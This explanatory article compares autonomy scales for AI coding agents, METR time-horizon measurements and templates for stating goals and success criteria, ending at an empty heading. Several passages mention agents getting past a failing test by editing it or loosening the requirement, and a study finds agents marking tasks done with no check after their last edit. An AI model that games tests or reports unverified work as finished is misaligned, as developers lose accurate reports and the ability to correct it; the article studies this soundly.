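# Levels of autonomy in AI coding agents and the objectives people set for them

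## What a coding agent does and what it is given

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results in a loop. A person describes a programming task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it for a few minutes or many hours, until it has a change to show or gets stuck. Leading products include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. These agents can write software without anyone watching each step, but people still mostly decide what to build, what the agent must leave alone and when the work is done. Public discussion tends to call all of this "autonomy", which makes it hard to tell whether someone means that an agent is skilled or only that nobody is supervising it.

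Programmers had automated help long before agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes how the jobs they hand over have grown. Early completion tools guessed the next word or line as a programmer typed. Later assistants wrote a whole function or file on request in a single step, and the programmer decided what to do with it. An agent takes on an entire feature or bug report and checks its own output along the way. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and found 456,535 proposed changes from the five products above up to 22 June 2025. Codex accounted for 411,621, although OpenAI had released it only on 16 May. The search relied on traces such as branch names and co-author lines, so it would have missed agent work submitted without them, and the figures are now more than a year old.

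The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Both definitions fit a coding agent well enough, but neither specifies how much a person has to be involved. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they were unsure how far the agent would go.

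### One run, from request to pull request

Suppose a developer runs a web service, a program that answers requests from other programs, called clients, over the internet. A few clients send so many requests that the others have to wait, so she wants to limit each client to 100 requests a minute.

The code for the service is in a repository, a folder that holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. She opens a coding agent there and types her request.

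A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through the harness, the software that gives the model tools and context, sets its permissions and runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to open a file. The harness checks that its settings allow this, opens the file, adds the contents to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

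In the developer's case, the agent spends its first passes reading. It searches for where requests enter the service and how the code already tells clients apart. It then writes a plan to count each client's requests, refuse any over 100 within a minute, and return an error that explains the refusal. Some harnesses show the user this plan and wait for a response, while others continue immediately. The agent then edits the code, perhaps in three or four files.

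Then the agent runs the tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result against an expected one. A project's collection of tests is its test suite. Suppose one old test now fails because it sends 150 requests from a single client while checking something unrelated. The harness passes the error message back to the model, and the agent has to revise its work. It could change the old test, exempt that client, or loosen the limit. The developer would be happy with only some of these changes, and the agent can't tell which from the error message.

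When the tests pass, the agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can merge into the project, send back for changes or reject. The pull request includes a short description and shows every added and deleted line. Li and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot completed half of its pull requests within 13 minutes. They also list the ability to hand a task to a human reviewer when needed as a defining property of a coding agent, so a run that stops early with a question has not necessarily failed.

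A turn starts with the developer's message and ends when the agent stops and returns control to her. A turn may include hundreds of passes through the loop, so the number of messages a person sends is a poor measure of how much the agent did.

### The objective

An objective is everything a person specifies for a piece of work, and it has three parts. The goal is the outcome she wants, which in this example is a service that no single client can overload. A constraint is a limit on how the agent may reach the goal. For example, the agent may not change the billing code or sign up for a paid service. The success criterion is the condition she will use to judge whether the work is done. It might require that a client's hundredth request in a minute goes through, the next one is refused, and every older test still passes.

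She may also have a specification, a written description of how the software must behave. Often there isn't one, or it is just the sentence she typed. That sentence leaves open what counts as a client (a user account or a network address, for example) and when a minute starts. The agent will settle both points as it writes the code, even if nobody notices there was a choice.

The limits matter more with agents than they did with earlier tools, because an agent can take actions as well as write code. Li and colleagues say the main risk with earlier assistants was invented or faulty code, while with agents it is unintended changes to the repository or the infrastructure around it. They describe the developer's role as becoming one of defining goals, constraints and permissions, and reviewing the final changes.

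### Autonomy, capability and agency

How often the developer hears from the agent while it works is a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Capability is what the agent can accomplish, whether or not anyone allows it to do so unsupervised. Agency, which many authors use interchangeably with autonomy, is defined as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. "Intention" here means any impetus to act, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a machine has a mind. In practice, an agent's agency depends heavily on its tools.

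Their example compares two agents to distinguish agency from autonomy. The first has only a calculator, so it can do very little and has little agency, but it has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. The second has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. Capability is also distinct from autonomy. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped job.

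The developer with the overloaded service could therefore use the same agent, with the same model and tools, in two different ways. She could have it ask before every edit and command, or have it work on its own until it has a finished pull request. Feng and colleagues base a scale on this difference, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer.

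Lassiter and Bent use the word differently. They describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which would make a better model more autonomous even if its user approved every step. The design sense is more useful for coding agents, because a harness setting can change an agent's autonomy in seconds. But Feng and colleagues grant that capability may influence autonomy, and a developer whose agent usually fails halfway has little reason to leave it running overnight.

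### What agents can do, and how METR measures it

The SWE-bench benchmark gives a model a Python project and a real GitHub issue, such as a bug report, then runs tests to check whether the model's edit resolves the issue. Li and colleagues contrast it with the messier work of live projects. Early models resolved few of the issues and later ones resolved far more, but in a 2026 audit OpenAI found flaws in many of the tests it examined.

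A score like that applies only to one set of problems, and models soon become too capable for that set to be a useful test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead reports a length of time, using a procedure explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then has agents attempt each task in six separate runs and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

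If t is the time a skilled human needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, a curve of this type has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the result is one half. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, to take round numbers, the agent would succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour ones. An even chance overall does not mean a coin toss on every task. METR gives the case of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

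On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a measurement of at least 16 hours. The same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Locating the curve's crossing point requires long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it passes. The suite has too few long tasks, so the figure is best read as a lower bound.

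According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours. The horizon also doesn't determine what the agent is allowed to do. A company can require a person to approve each command even when its model has a very long horizon, so a highly capable agent can have little autonomy.

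METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. An engineer who knows the project might finish it much sooner. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

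METR has since widened the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

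Figures from real work are lower than the chart would suggest. OpenAI tracks its agents' success on its own researchers' tasks, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported the latest numbers in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. Success on this work therefore drops below half at a few hours, whereas the estimate for an older model from another company on METR's suite was 16 hours or more. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved,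 so the rise since March may not be due only to greater capability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. He reports gaps of 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, but these compare the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from a general capability index, so some of the discrepancy may come from the extrapolation. Still, it is hard to dispute that agents manage shorter tasks inside the companies than on METR's chart. METR would not be surprised by this, since its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and it reports that agents do substantially worse when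 people score the work as a whole.

An independent trial of newer models found much the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two that lead Epoch's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

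## How levels of autonomy are defined

Researchers and practitioners have published about a dozen numbered scales for how much a coding agent does, or may do, on its own. These scales measure different things, so two people who agree on the facts about an agent can still rate it differently. One might place it at level 4 based on how rarely it contacts its user, while another places it at level 2 based on how much proof supports its work.

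### Two older scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely and divided control between person and computer into ten levels. *DAnTE* (Melegati and Guerra, 2023) reproduces a version that other researchers adapted for software engineering. At level 1 the person weighs the options, decides and acts. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down and finally recommends one, but the person still decides and acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. At level 7 it acts and must then report to the person, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10 it also decides whether to act.

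A coding agent that asks before each command is at level 5. But the scale applies to one decision at a time, and an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a run. It might edit files at level 7 and install packages at level 5, so no single level describes the whole run.

Researchers have tested scales of this kind on people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between a human operator and a computer. It focused on the intermediate levels, which might keep operators involved enough to know what was going on.

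The better-known precursor is the set of levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued in 2014 and revised in 2021. At level 0 a person does all the driving. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when it alerts them. At level 4 no one has to take over while the system is within its permitted conditions, and at level 5 the conditions are unrestricted.

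SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the levels on who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback, the duty to take over when the automation fails. The level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at different levels on the same trip. Roles are set by the system's design, regardless of how people behave. A driver using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver even if she neglects it by not watching the road.

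ANSI's *Defining Automated Driving Systems in SAE J 3016-2021* (2018) explains that the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds or traffic. The driving task covers real-time control of the car but not strategic decisions, such as where to go. The standard also discourages the term "autonomous vehicle", because even a very self-sufficient car depends on communication and cooperation with others.

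### Five roles for the user

In Feng and colleagues' worked example of their five user roles, the model, its tools, its environment and the request stay the same, and only the arrangement between user and agent changes. The developer who wants to limit each client of her web service to 100 requests a minute could take any of the five roles.

As an operator, the developer runs the whole job. She decides to count requests, picks the file where the counter goes and writes the code, while the agent completes her lines or explains on request how the service tells clients apart. The agent may suggest a next step but carries it out only after she approves. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and to people who want to learn a skill rather than hand it over.

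As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly. She might decide for herself what counts as a client, and have the agent write the counter and its tests. They then work at the same time and exchange more messages than at any other level. She can change the agent's code or take over its part at any time.

A user acting as a consultant gives advice and leaves the work to the agent. The agent plans the change, carries it out over a longer period, and asks her for knowledge and preferences, such as whether "client" means a user account or a network address. She can pause the agent, comment on its plan and have it redo a step, but she directs it through messages, and the product may give her no way to take over directly. This limit is less clear for coding agents, because if the agent works in a folder on her own laptop,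 she can always open a file and edit it, even if the product wasn't designed for that. An agent on a remote machine fits the description better.

The agent contacts an approver only when it can't continue alone, because it lacks a password, is stuck, or has reached an action that needs her approval. She can list these actions before the run, such as installing a package or changing the live service. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It would ask a consultant an open question about what a client is, but would tell an approver that it has chosen user accounts and ask her to confirm or reject that choice.

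An observer can only read the log and press an emergency stop. When the old test that sends 150 requests fails, the agent keeps trying or finds a way around the problem. The observer learns afterwards whether it changed the test, exempted that client or loosened the limit. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it can be useful in a closed environment that contains mistakes, or where the material is so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

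A coding agent's vendor builds modes with different amounts of autonomy, and the user picks one for the job. The levels don't rank agents by quality, and an agent at a lower level may be no safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a single approval to do so. The two are at different levels, but their risks are similar if a simple approval from the user unlocks the same behavior.

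The user in this scale can also be another AI agent. A worker agent that keeps consulting a manager agent would therefore rank low in autonomy, even if no person was monitoring either one. Judging whether people are in control requires knowing both the user's role and whether the user is a person.

Feng and colleagues also propose that a government institute, a nonprofit or a company issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A change to any of these could require a renewal. Coding agents often gain new tools, so their developers might have to renew frequently.

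To assign an agent a level, an evaluator would run it on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reached the required success rate would count as level 5. If it fell short, a standby user would approve and reject its actions, then advise it, then work alongside it, until it passed. However, an agent could get a low level simply because it's bad at the tasks, which would bring capability back into a scale designed to exclude it. Both the certificates and the test are still only proposals.

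### How much of the work the agent does

Most autonomy scales for software copy the numbering of the levels of driving automation and rank tools by how much of the work they do.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines levels of autonomy by how broad an instruction the software can handle. Level 0 is a plain text editor. At level 1, the software predicts the next few words of code, and at level 2, it turns a description of a change into a block of code. At level 3, it turns a technical goal, such as adding a cache, into a plan of changes across the project. At level 4, it receives a mandate within one specialty, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and works out the technical goals itself. At level 5, it could do this in any area, including unfamiliar ones.

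Hassan and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and formulate goals, which differs from working without a user's involvement. "Limit each client to 100 requests a minute" is a level 3 instruction. "Keep the service available to everyone" would be level 4, because the agent would have to come up with the rate limit itself. They classed Devin, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Jules as products that aimed for level 3.

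Neubig's *Levels of Autonomy in AI-enhanced Software Engineering* also adapts the driving levels. Its level 4 requires a system that can do all the tasks of software development while people closely supervise the product. Neubig put Devin at this level, along with a competing agent he was helping to build. In a third adaptation, by Melegati and Guerra, a level 4 tool produces a complete solution that a developer still checks. In 2023 they found no tool that did this reliably. Today's agents do it for many small jobs, so the same product could be at level 3 or level 4 depending on which adaptation one uses.

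The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro also based his levels on those used for driving. In *The Five Levels*, he wrote that he had seen dozens of companies try to use AI for coding, and that each had moved through the same levels. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *The Five Levels*, describes them by the role left for the human. The first is "spicy autocomplete". Next, the AI is like an intern who writes unimportant snippets under full review, and then like a junior developer whose every line a person still reads. At level 3, the AI writes most of the code and the human becomes a full-time reviewer. At level 4, the human works like an engineering manager, discussing specifications and plans while agents do the rest. Level 5 is a system that turns specifications into software, called the "dark factory" after robot factories that keep the lights off because nobody works there.

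Willison had talked to one team that worked this way, which he later identified as StrongDM's AI group. Nobody there reads the code. Instead, the team designs the tests, simulations and demonstrations that have to prove the software works. He found the results very convincing and noted that some members had more than 20 years of experience with high-reliability systems. This is one observer's impression of one very small team, so it shows that people do work at the highest level, but not how often it goes well. Shapiro's claim that every company goes through the same levels is also based on the companies he happened to see.

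### Who repairs a failure, and where the agent may work

*Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) Adopts the driving standard's numbered levels and also specifies the software task, the domain in which the tool can do it, who is responsible for the fallback, and a minimal risk condition. In driving, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state, such as a car parked on the shoulder. For the web service, it might be running the old version again, without the rate limit.

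Staron's *Levels of automated code development* summarizes the levels. At level 1 the system completes code as the programmer types, and at level 2 it produces whole functions or classes. At level 3 it carries out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug, within a constrained domain, and a human remains the final fallback. At level 4 it develops entire subsystems in a broader domain and is responsible for the operational fallback. At level 5 it works in any domain and handles all recovery. The step from level 3 to level 4 therefore depends on who handles failures more than on how long the agent works or how much it writes. For example, an agent is at level 3 if its developer has to step in when the rate limit locks out paying customers.

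Chen and colleagues assign a level to a specific configuration doing a specific task in a specific domain, never to a brand. Of the 30 configurations of current tools they rated, six were at level 1, nine at level 2, fifteen at level 3, and none at level 4 or 5.

Three independent raters also classified the same 30 configurations, using prepared documents with the vendors' names hidden. All three gave the same level in 28 cases, and they were only one level apart in the other two. That is very high agreement, but the raters never ran the tools. The result shows that people can apply the rules consistently, not that the tools do what their documentation claims or that a level 3 tool is safer or more productive than a level 2 one.

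### Which decisions belong to the agent

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, are a different group from Hassan and colleagues, despite the similar name. They split authority into four dimensions: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and rearranging the collaboration itself, for example by changing who takes part or which rules apply. With 1 for authority that the agent has and 0 for authority it lacks, in that order, the levels are:

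AL0, passive tool: 0, 0, 0, 0

AL1, suggestive assistant: 0, 0, 0, 0, though it may offer suggestions

AL2, delegated executor: 1, 0, 0, 0

AL3, proactive actor: 1, 1, 1, 0

AL4, autonomous orchestrator: 1, 1, 1, 1

They write the level as a function of the task, the context and the collaboration pattern:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The formula is qualitative and means that the same agent can be at AL3 on a prototype and at AL2 on strictly regulated software. Hasan and colleagues also relate their levels to Sheridan and Verplank's, where a delegated executor corresponds roughly to levels 5 and 6. At those levels, the computer acts with the person's approval or unless the person objects.

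Four yes-or-no dimensions allow sixteen combinations, but the scale includes only four of them. An ordinary coding agent, for example, breaks the rate-limit job into steps without asking but doesn't look for other work. Hasan and colleagues define "starting tasks" as starting something new without any outside trigger, which would put the agent between AL2 and AL3. Their description of AL3 is looser and requires only that an agent start sub-tasks within its assigned work, which would put this agent at AL3. The four separate answers are more useful than the level that summarizes them. Hasan and colleagues call their work visionary and illustrate it only on paper, with a single tool for analyzing software requirements.

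### What the agent may do without asking

Security researchers classify agents by autonomy because each new permission can increase the damage that mistakes or attackers cause. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels by what the agent can do without permission and what a human must still approve. Vibe coding here means building software mainly by describing it in ordinary language.

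At level 0 the tool suggests text for the line the developer is writing, and at level 1 it produces code fragments that she may copy into the project. At level 2 it proposes edits across several files, and she accepts or rejects each set. At level 3 it runs commands, runs tests and installs packages, while she supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4 she approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request. At level 5 the agent starts maintenance and improvement work on its own, and people set the policies and handle exceptions.

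Jha and colleagues single out the steps to levels 3 and 4. At level 3 and above, a flaw can damage the developer's machine or a build server because the agent executes actions instead of only proposing them. At level 4 and above, a flaw can enter shared systems before anyone has checked it. The level describes how someone uses the agent, so the same product can be at level 2 for a developer who approves every change and at level 4 for one who leaves it running in the cloud.

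An agent that checks its own work by running tests has to run commands, which puts it above level 2. Hassan and colleagues also put the main coding agents at level 3, and half the configurations that Chen and colleagues examined are at level 3 of their scale. Those two scales don't distinguish between approving each command and reading one pull request in the morning. The scales from Jha and colleagues and from Feng and colleagues do. However, Jha and colleagues used their levels to organize 142 studies of particular threats and defenses, and didn't test the levels themselves.

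### What evidence an agent needs before it gets a level

The scales so far describe a level of autonomy that someone has already chosen. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes conditions for choosing the level. An agent would earn a level for a class of tasks by passing an evidence gate, and lose it if its record got worse.

On this scale, a level 0 agent only proposes code and doesn't have to provide evidence. At level 1 it edits files with a person's approval, and the system reports how much of its work went unchecked. At level 2 it edits and returns its work without approval for each step, but every claim that something is finished must have proof or carry a visible flag. The person reviews only flagged or disputed work. At level 3 several agents build on one another's output, which requires a record of which session produced each version of a file. At level 4 they merge and deploy code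 within a policy. This requires signed records of where each piece came from, a history that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal of the permission if a change breaks something that worked before (a regression).

To decide when to demote an agent, Khan and K S propose rerunning known tasks whenever the model or the agent changes, and monitoring results from live use. If a new model stopped without testing its last edit more often, and this pushed the share of unverified work past the threshold, the agent would drop a level even if the new model wrote better code on average.

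The two authors, who work at Intel, tested the measurements on 45 sessions from a single developer between April and October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark. The remaining 42% or so had some proof, compared with the proposed level 3 target of at least 95%.

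The estimate could be too high or too low. The log doesn't show tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent, so some of the "unverified" work was in fact checked. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The data come from one developer using one product, so they don't establish the rate for anyone else. The measurements are decent evidence that an agent's report of finished work needs checking. The gates and their thresholds remain proposals, and nobody has shown that agents which pass them cause fewer problems.

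### One agent or many

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) objects to using a single scale for autonomy. He criticizes a popular one by the programmer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building your own orchestrator, a program that assigns work to many agents. Osmani thinks this scale worked fairly well until early 2026, but he objects that a single level combines how much autonomy a person gives one agent with how well that person can coordinate many.

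He puts these on two axes. The agency axis runs from an agent that suggests an action and waits, to one that works on a bounded task and reports back as it goes, to one that pursues a goal by trying different approaches and returns with evidence. This axis is closer to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy than to what they call agency. The orchestration axis runs from a single agent, to several agents in separate copies of the project, to a system that takes jobs from a queue and brings in a person only when something goes wrong.

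Twenty agents that each propose one small fix and wait for approval are low on agency and fairly high on orchestration, while the agent that works alone on the rate limit all night is high on agency and low on orchestration. Osmani associates long solo runs with drift from the objective and outdated context, and parallel runs with conflicting edits and duplicated decisions. A team that has learned to handle one kind of failure may not be ready for the other, so he advises moving up one axis at a time.

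Osmani nevertheless offers six levels: assist, supervised action, scoped task delegation, goal-driven autonomy, parallel delegation, and managed-by-exception orchestration. Levels 0 to 3 are defined by increasing agency, and levels 4 and 5 by orchestration. The twenty cautious agents are therefore at level 1 by their permissions and level 4 by their number, which is the confusion he set out to remove. The two axes are the stronger part of his proposal. The metamodel has a similar weakness, since its top level requires authority over how agents work together as well as authority over the task.

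### The scales compared

| Scale | What sets the level | Range | Top level | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, acts and reports | 1–10 | Computer decides whether to act and report | Experiments with human operators on scales of this kind |
| SAE | Who drives, who is the fallback, in which conditions | 0–5 | Car drives itself in all conditions | Industry standard for cars, untested for software |
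| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1–5 | User can only watch or stop the agent | None |
| Melegati and Guerra | Share of the work | 0–5 | Tool builds everything from requirements | Authors classified existing tools |
| Hassan and colleagues | Breadth of the instruction | 0–5 | Agent handles general mandates in any area | None |
| Shapiro, in *The Five Levels* | Share of the work left to people | 0–5 | Specifications in, software out | Personal observation |
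| Chen and colleagues | Fallback and permitted domain | 0–5 | System handles all recovery in any domain | Three raters agreed on 28 of 30 classifications |
| Hasan and colleagues | Authority over four kinds of decision | 0–4 | Agent can rearrange the collaboration | One illustration on paper |
| Jha and colleagues | Actions allowed without permission | 0–5 | Agent starts work on its own within a policy | None |
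| Khan and K S | Permissions, with evidence required for each | 0–4 | Agents merge and deploy within a policy | Measurements from one developer, gates untested |
| Osmani | Reach of one agent, then number of agents | 0–5 | Manager agent runs the others | Practitioner's experience |

People who apply a scale independently should arrive at the same level, and the level should predict something worth knowing, such as how often faulty changes get through or how long a review takes. Among the software scales here, only the one by Chen and colleagues has passed a test of agreement with independent raters, and that test used documents. None has passed a test of prediction. The US Department of Transportation adopted the SAE levels, which makes them a shared vocabulary but is not evidence that they suit software.

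### One overnight run on four scales

Suppose the developer gives her agent the rate-limit task at 11 p.m. and goes to bed. The agent can edit a copy of the repository, run commands and install packages on an isolated machine. By morning it has opened a pull request, and its changes don't reach the live service until she merges them.

Feng and colleagues would place this at level 4 of 5. She took no part in the work, but she must approve the merge and can send the change back, so she is an approver rather than an observer.

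Jha and colleagues would also call it level 4, on a scale from 0 to 5. The agent planned, wrote, tested and submitted the change without step-by-step approval, and she judges only the outcome. It is level 4 on both scales because both depend on what a person still has to approve.

On Chen and colleagues' scale, this is level 3. The agent completed a multi-step task within a limited domain, but if the rate limit doesn't work correctly after the merge, the developer has to notice and fix it.

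Khan and K S would allow level 2 at most, which lets the agent return finished work without approval of each step. But if the log shows that the agent edited a file after its last test run and then declared the job done without flagging the untested edit, it hasn't met the requirement for level 2, and she should go back to approving its edits as at level 1.

Changing one part of the set-up can change its level on some scales and not others. If she stays up and approves every command, the run drops to level 3 for Jha and colleagues and well below 4 for Feng and colleagues, but stays at 3 for Chen and colleagues because she was already the fallback. If she goes to bed as before, but the company adds software that monitors the live service after each merge and restores the old version when errors rise, the software takes over part of the fallback. This brings the set-up closer to level 4 for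 Chen and colleagues, but its level stays the same for Feng and colleagues because she still approves the merge.

### How far the driving analogy holds

Some of the driving standard transfers well to software. SAE assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, and several software scales similarly assign it to a configuration or a way of working rather than to a product. The concept of fallback is also useful because it identifies a duty that vendors and users could otherwise each leave to the other.

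The permitted domain is harder to transfer from cars to software. A company can limit a car to mapped streets, daylight and a certain speed, and can then check whether the car is within those limits. But two software projects can both fit the description "web services in Python with good tests" when one is tidy and the other depends on an undocumented quirk that only a former employee understood. Chen and colleagues require a declared domain for every classification, so someone at least has to write it down.

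The driving task does not include choosing a destination, so even a level 5 car goes where its passenger tells it. Melegati and Guerra keep this division in their scale, where a developer still specifies the requirements at the top level. In Hassan and colleagues' scale, however, level 4 and 5 agents turn a broad mandate into goals of their own, much as if a car chose its own destination. Whether an agent can choose goals is separate from whether it can reach them, but putting the two in sequence on one scale suggests that one develops into the other.

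Hassan and colleagues cite findings from other fields that higher levels of automation often move the risk from failures of execution to failures of supervision, as people lose track of the situation and handovers go badly. Developers who review a coding agent's work face the same danger, because someone who opens a large pull request that an agent wrote overnight didn't see any of the decisions that led to it.

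A person supervising a coding agent has more time to take over than a driver does. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips where, to stay safe, you must drive when prompted from trips where you must do so only to reach your destination. An agent that gets stuck at two in the morning because it lacks a password is normally like the second kind of trip. It stops, and its supervisor wakes up to an unfinished job. If the same agent can change the live service, the situation may be like the first kind, with nobody awake to take over.

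She can also undo most of what the agent did, unlike a driver after a collision, because the repository keeps the history of every change. If the agent's overnight work is bad and she hasn't merged it, she loses some computing time and the time she spent on the review. After a merge, she can usually still restore the old code. But restoring the code doesn't bring back deleted customer data, recall an email, reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in the logs of 16 of their 45 sessions.

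Osmani ties the acceptable level of autonomy to how quickly someone would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it, and what evidence would prove the work correct. He argues that an agent can therefore have more autonomy when it restructures a payment system with strong tests, separate reviewer agents and an easy way to undo changes than when it writes documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

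## How people state goals and success criteria

Strong tests and careful reviewers help only if somebody has decided what the software should do. The developer's instruction to limit each client to 100 requests a minute leaves much of that undecided. She wants a service that nobody can overload, but before an agent works on the task overnight, she has to describe how the software should behave and how anyone can tell that the work is finished.

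### The parts of a task description

Osmani recommends writing a contract with eight parts before every agent run. The goal is an outcome, not an activity or technique. The scope is the area the agent works in and the techniques it may use, and the non-goals are results it shouldn't pursue. Tools and permissions cover how it can act on other systems. The stopping condition is ideally based on a measurement. Evidence is the test output, logs or screenshots that confirm the result independently of the agent's account. Escalation specifies who gets involved when something goes wrong. The budget limits time, attempts and tokens, which are the units of text a model processes.

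For the rate limit, the developer might write:

Goal: One busy client can't make the others wait. Each user account may make at most 100 requests in any 60 seconds.

Scope: The code that receives requests, and its tests.

Non-goals: No separate limits for paying customers, and no general speed improvements.

People can specify an agent's tools and permissions along with its goal. For example, they might let it read the whole repository, edit a separate copy and run the tests, but forbid it to change the billing code, sign up for any service or connect to the live system.

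The agent stops when new tests show that an account's 100th request succeeds and its 101st gets an error explaining the limit, and when all older tests pass without changes.

The evidence is the output of a full test run after the last edit and a log of a trial in which one account sends 150 requests while another sends ten.

Escalation: If an older test can't pass under the limit, stop and show me the test.

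Budget: Two hours, and at most three attempts at the same problem.

The goal and non-goals describe the outcome she wants. The scope, permissions and budget are constraints, although the agent may ignore a written constraint unless the harness also enforces it. The stopping condition and the evidence make up the success criterion. Escalation applies when the agent can't meet the objective as written, which will happen here because the old test that sends 150 requests can't pass unchanged under a genuine limit.

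Companies use similar templates. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. It opens with a single statement of the work, then lists what is in and out of scope and which files the agent should expect to change. The agent must treat a list of acceptance tests as its stopping criterion. The template ends with forbidden actions, such as touching certain folders or making certain kinds of change without referring them to a person.

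One engineer at the bank worked this way with four agents on a project planned for four people. The work took three three-week sprints instead of six, and the engineer accepted 90% of the generated code without restructuring it. Undocumented behavior in older systems caused the most rework. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that specification quality limited the results more than model capability did. But this was one project with one experienced engineer, the bank's own staff helped write the report, and nobody varied the specifications or the models to compare their effects.

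### Goal modes in Codex and Claude Code

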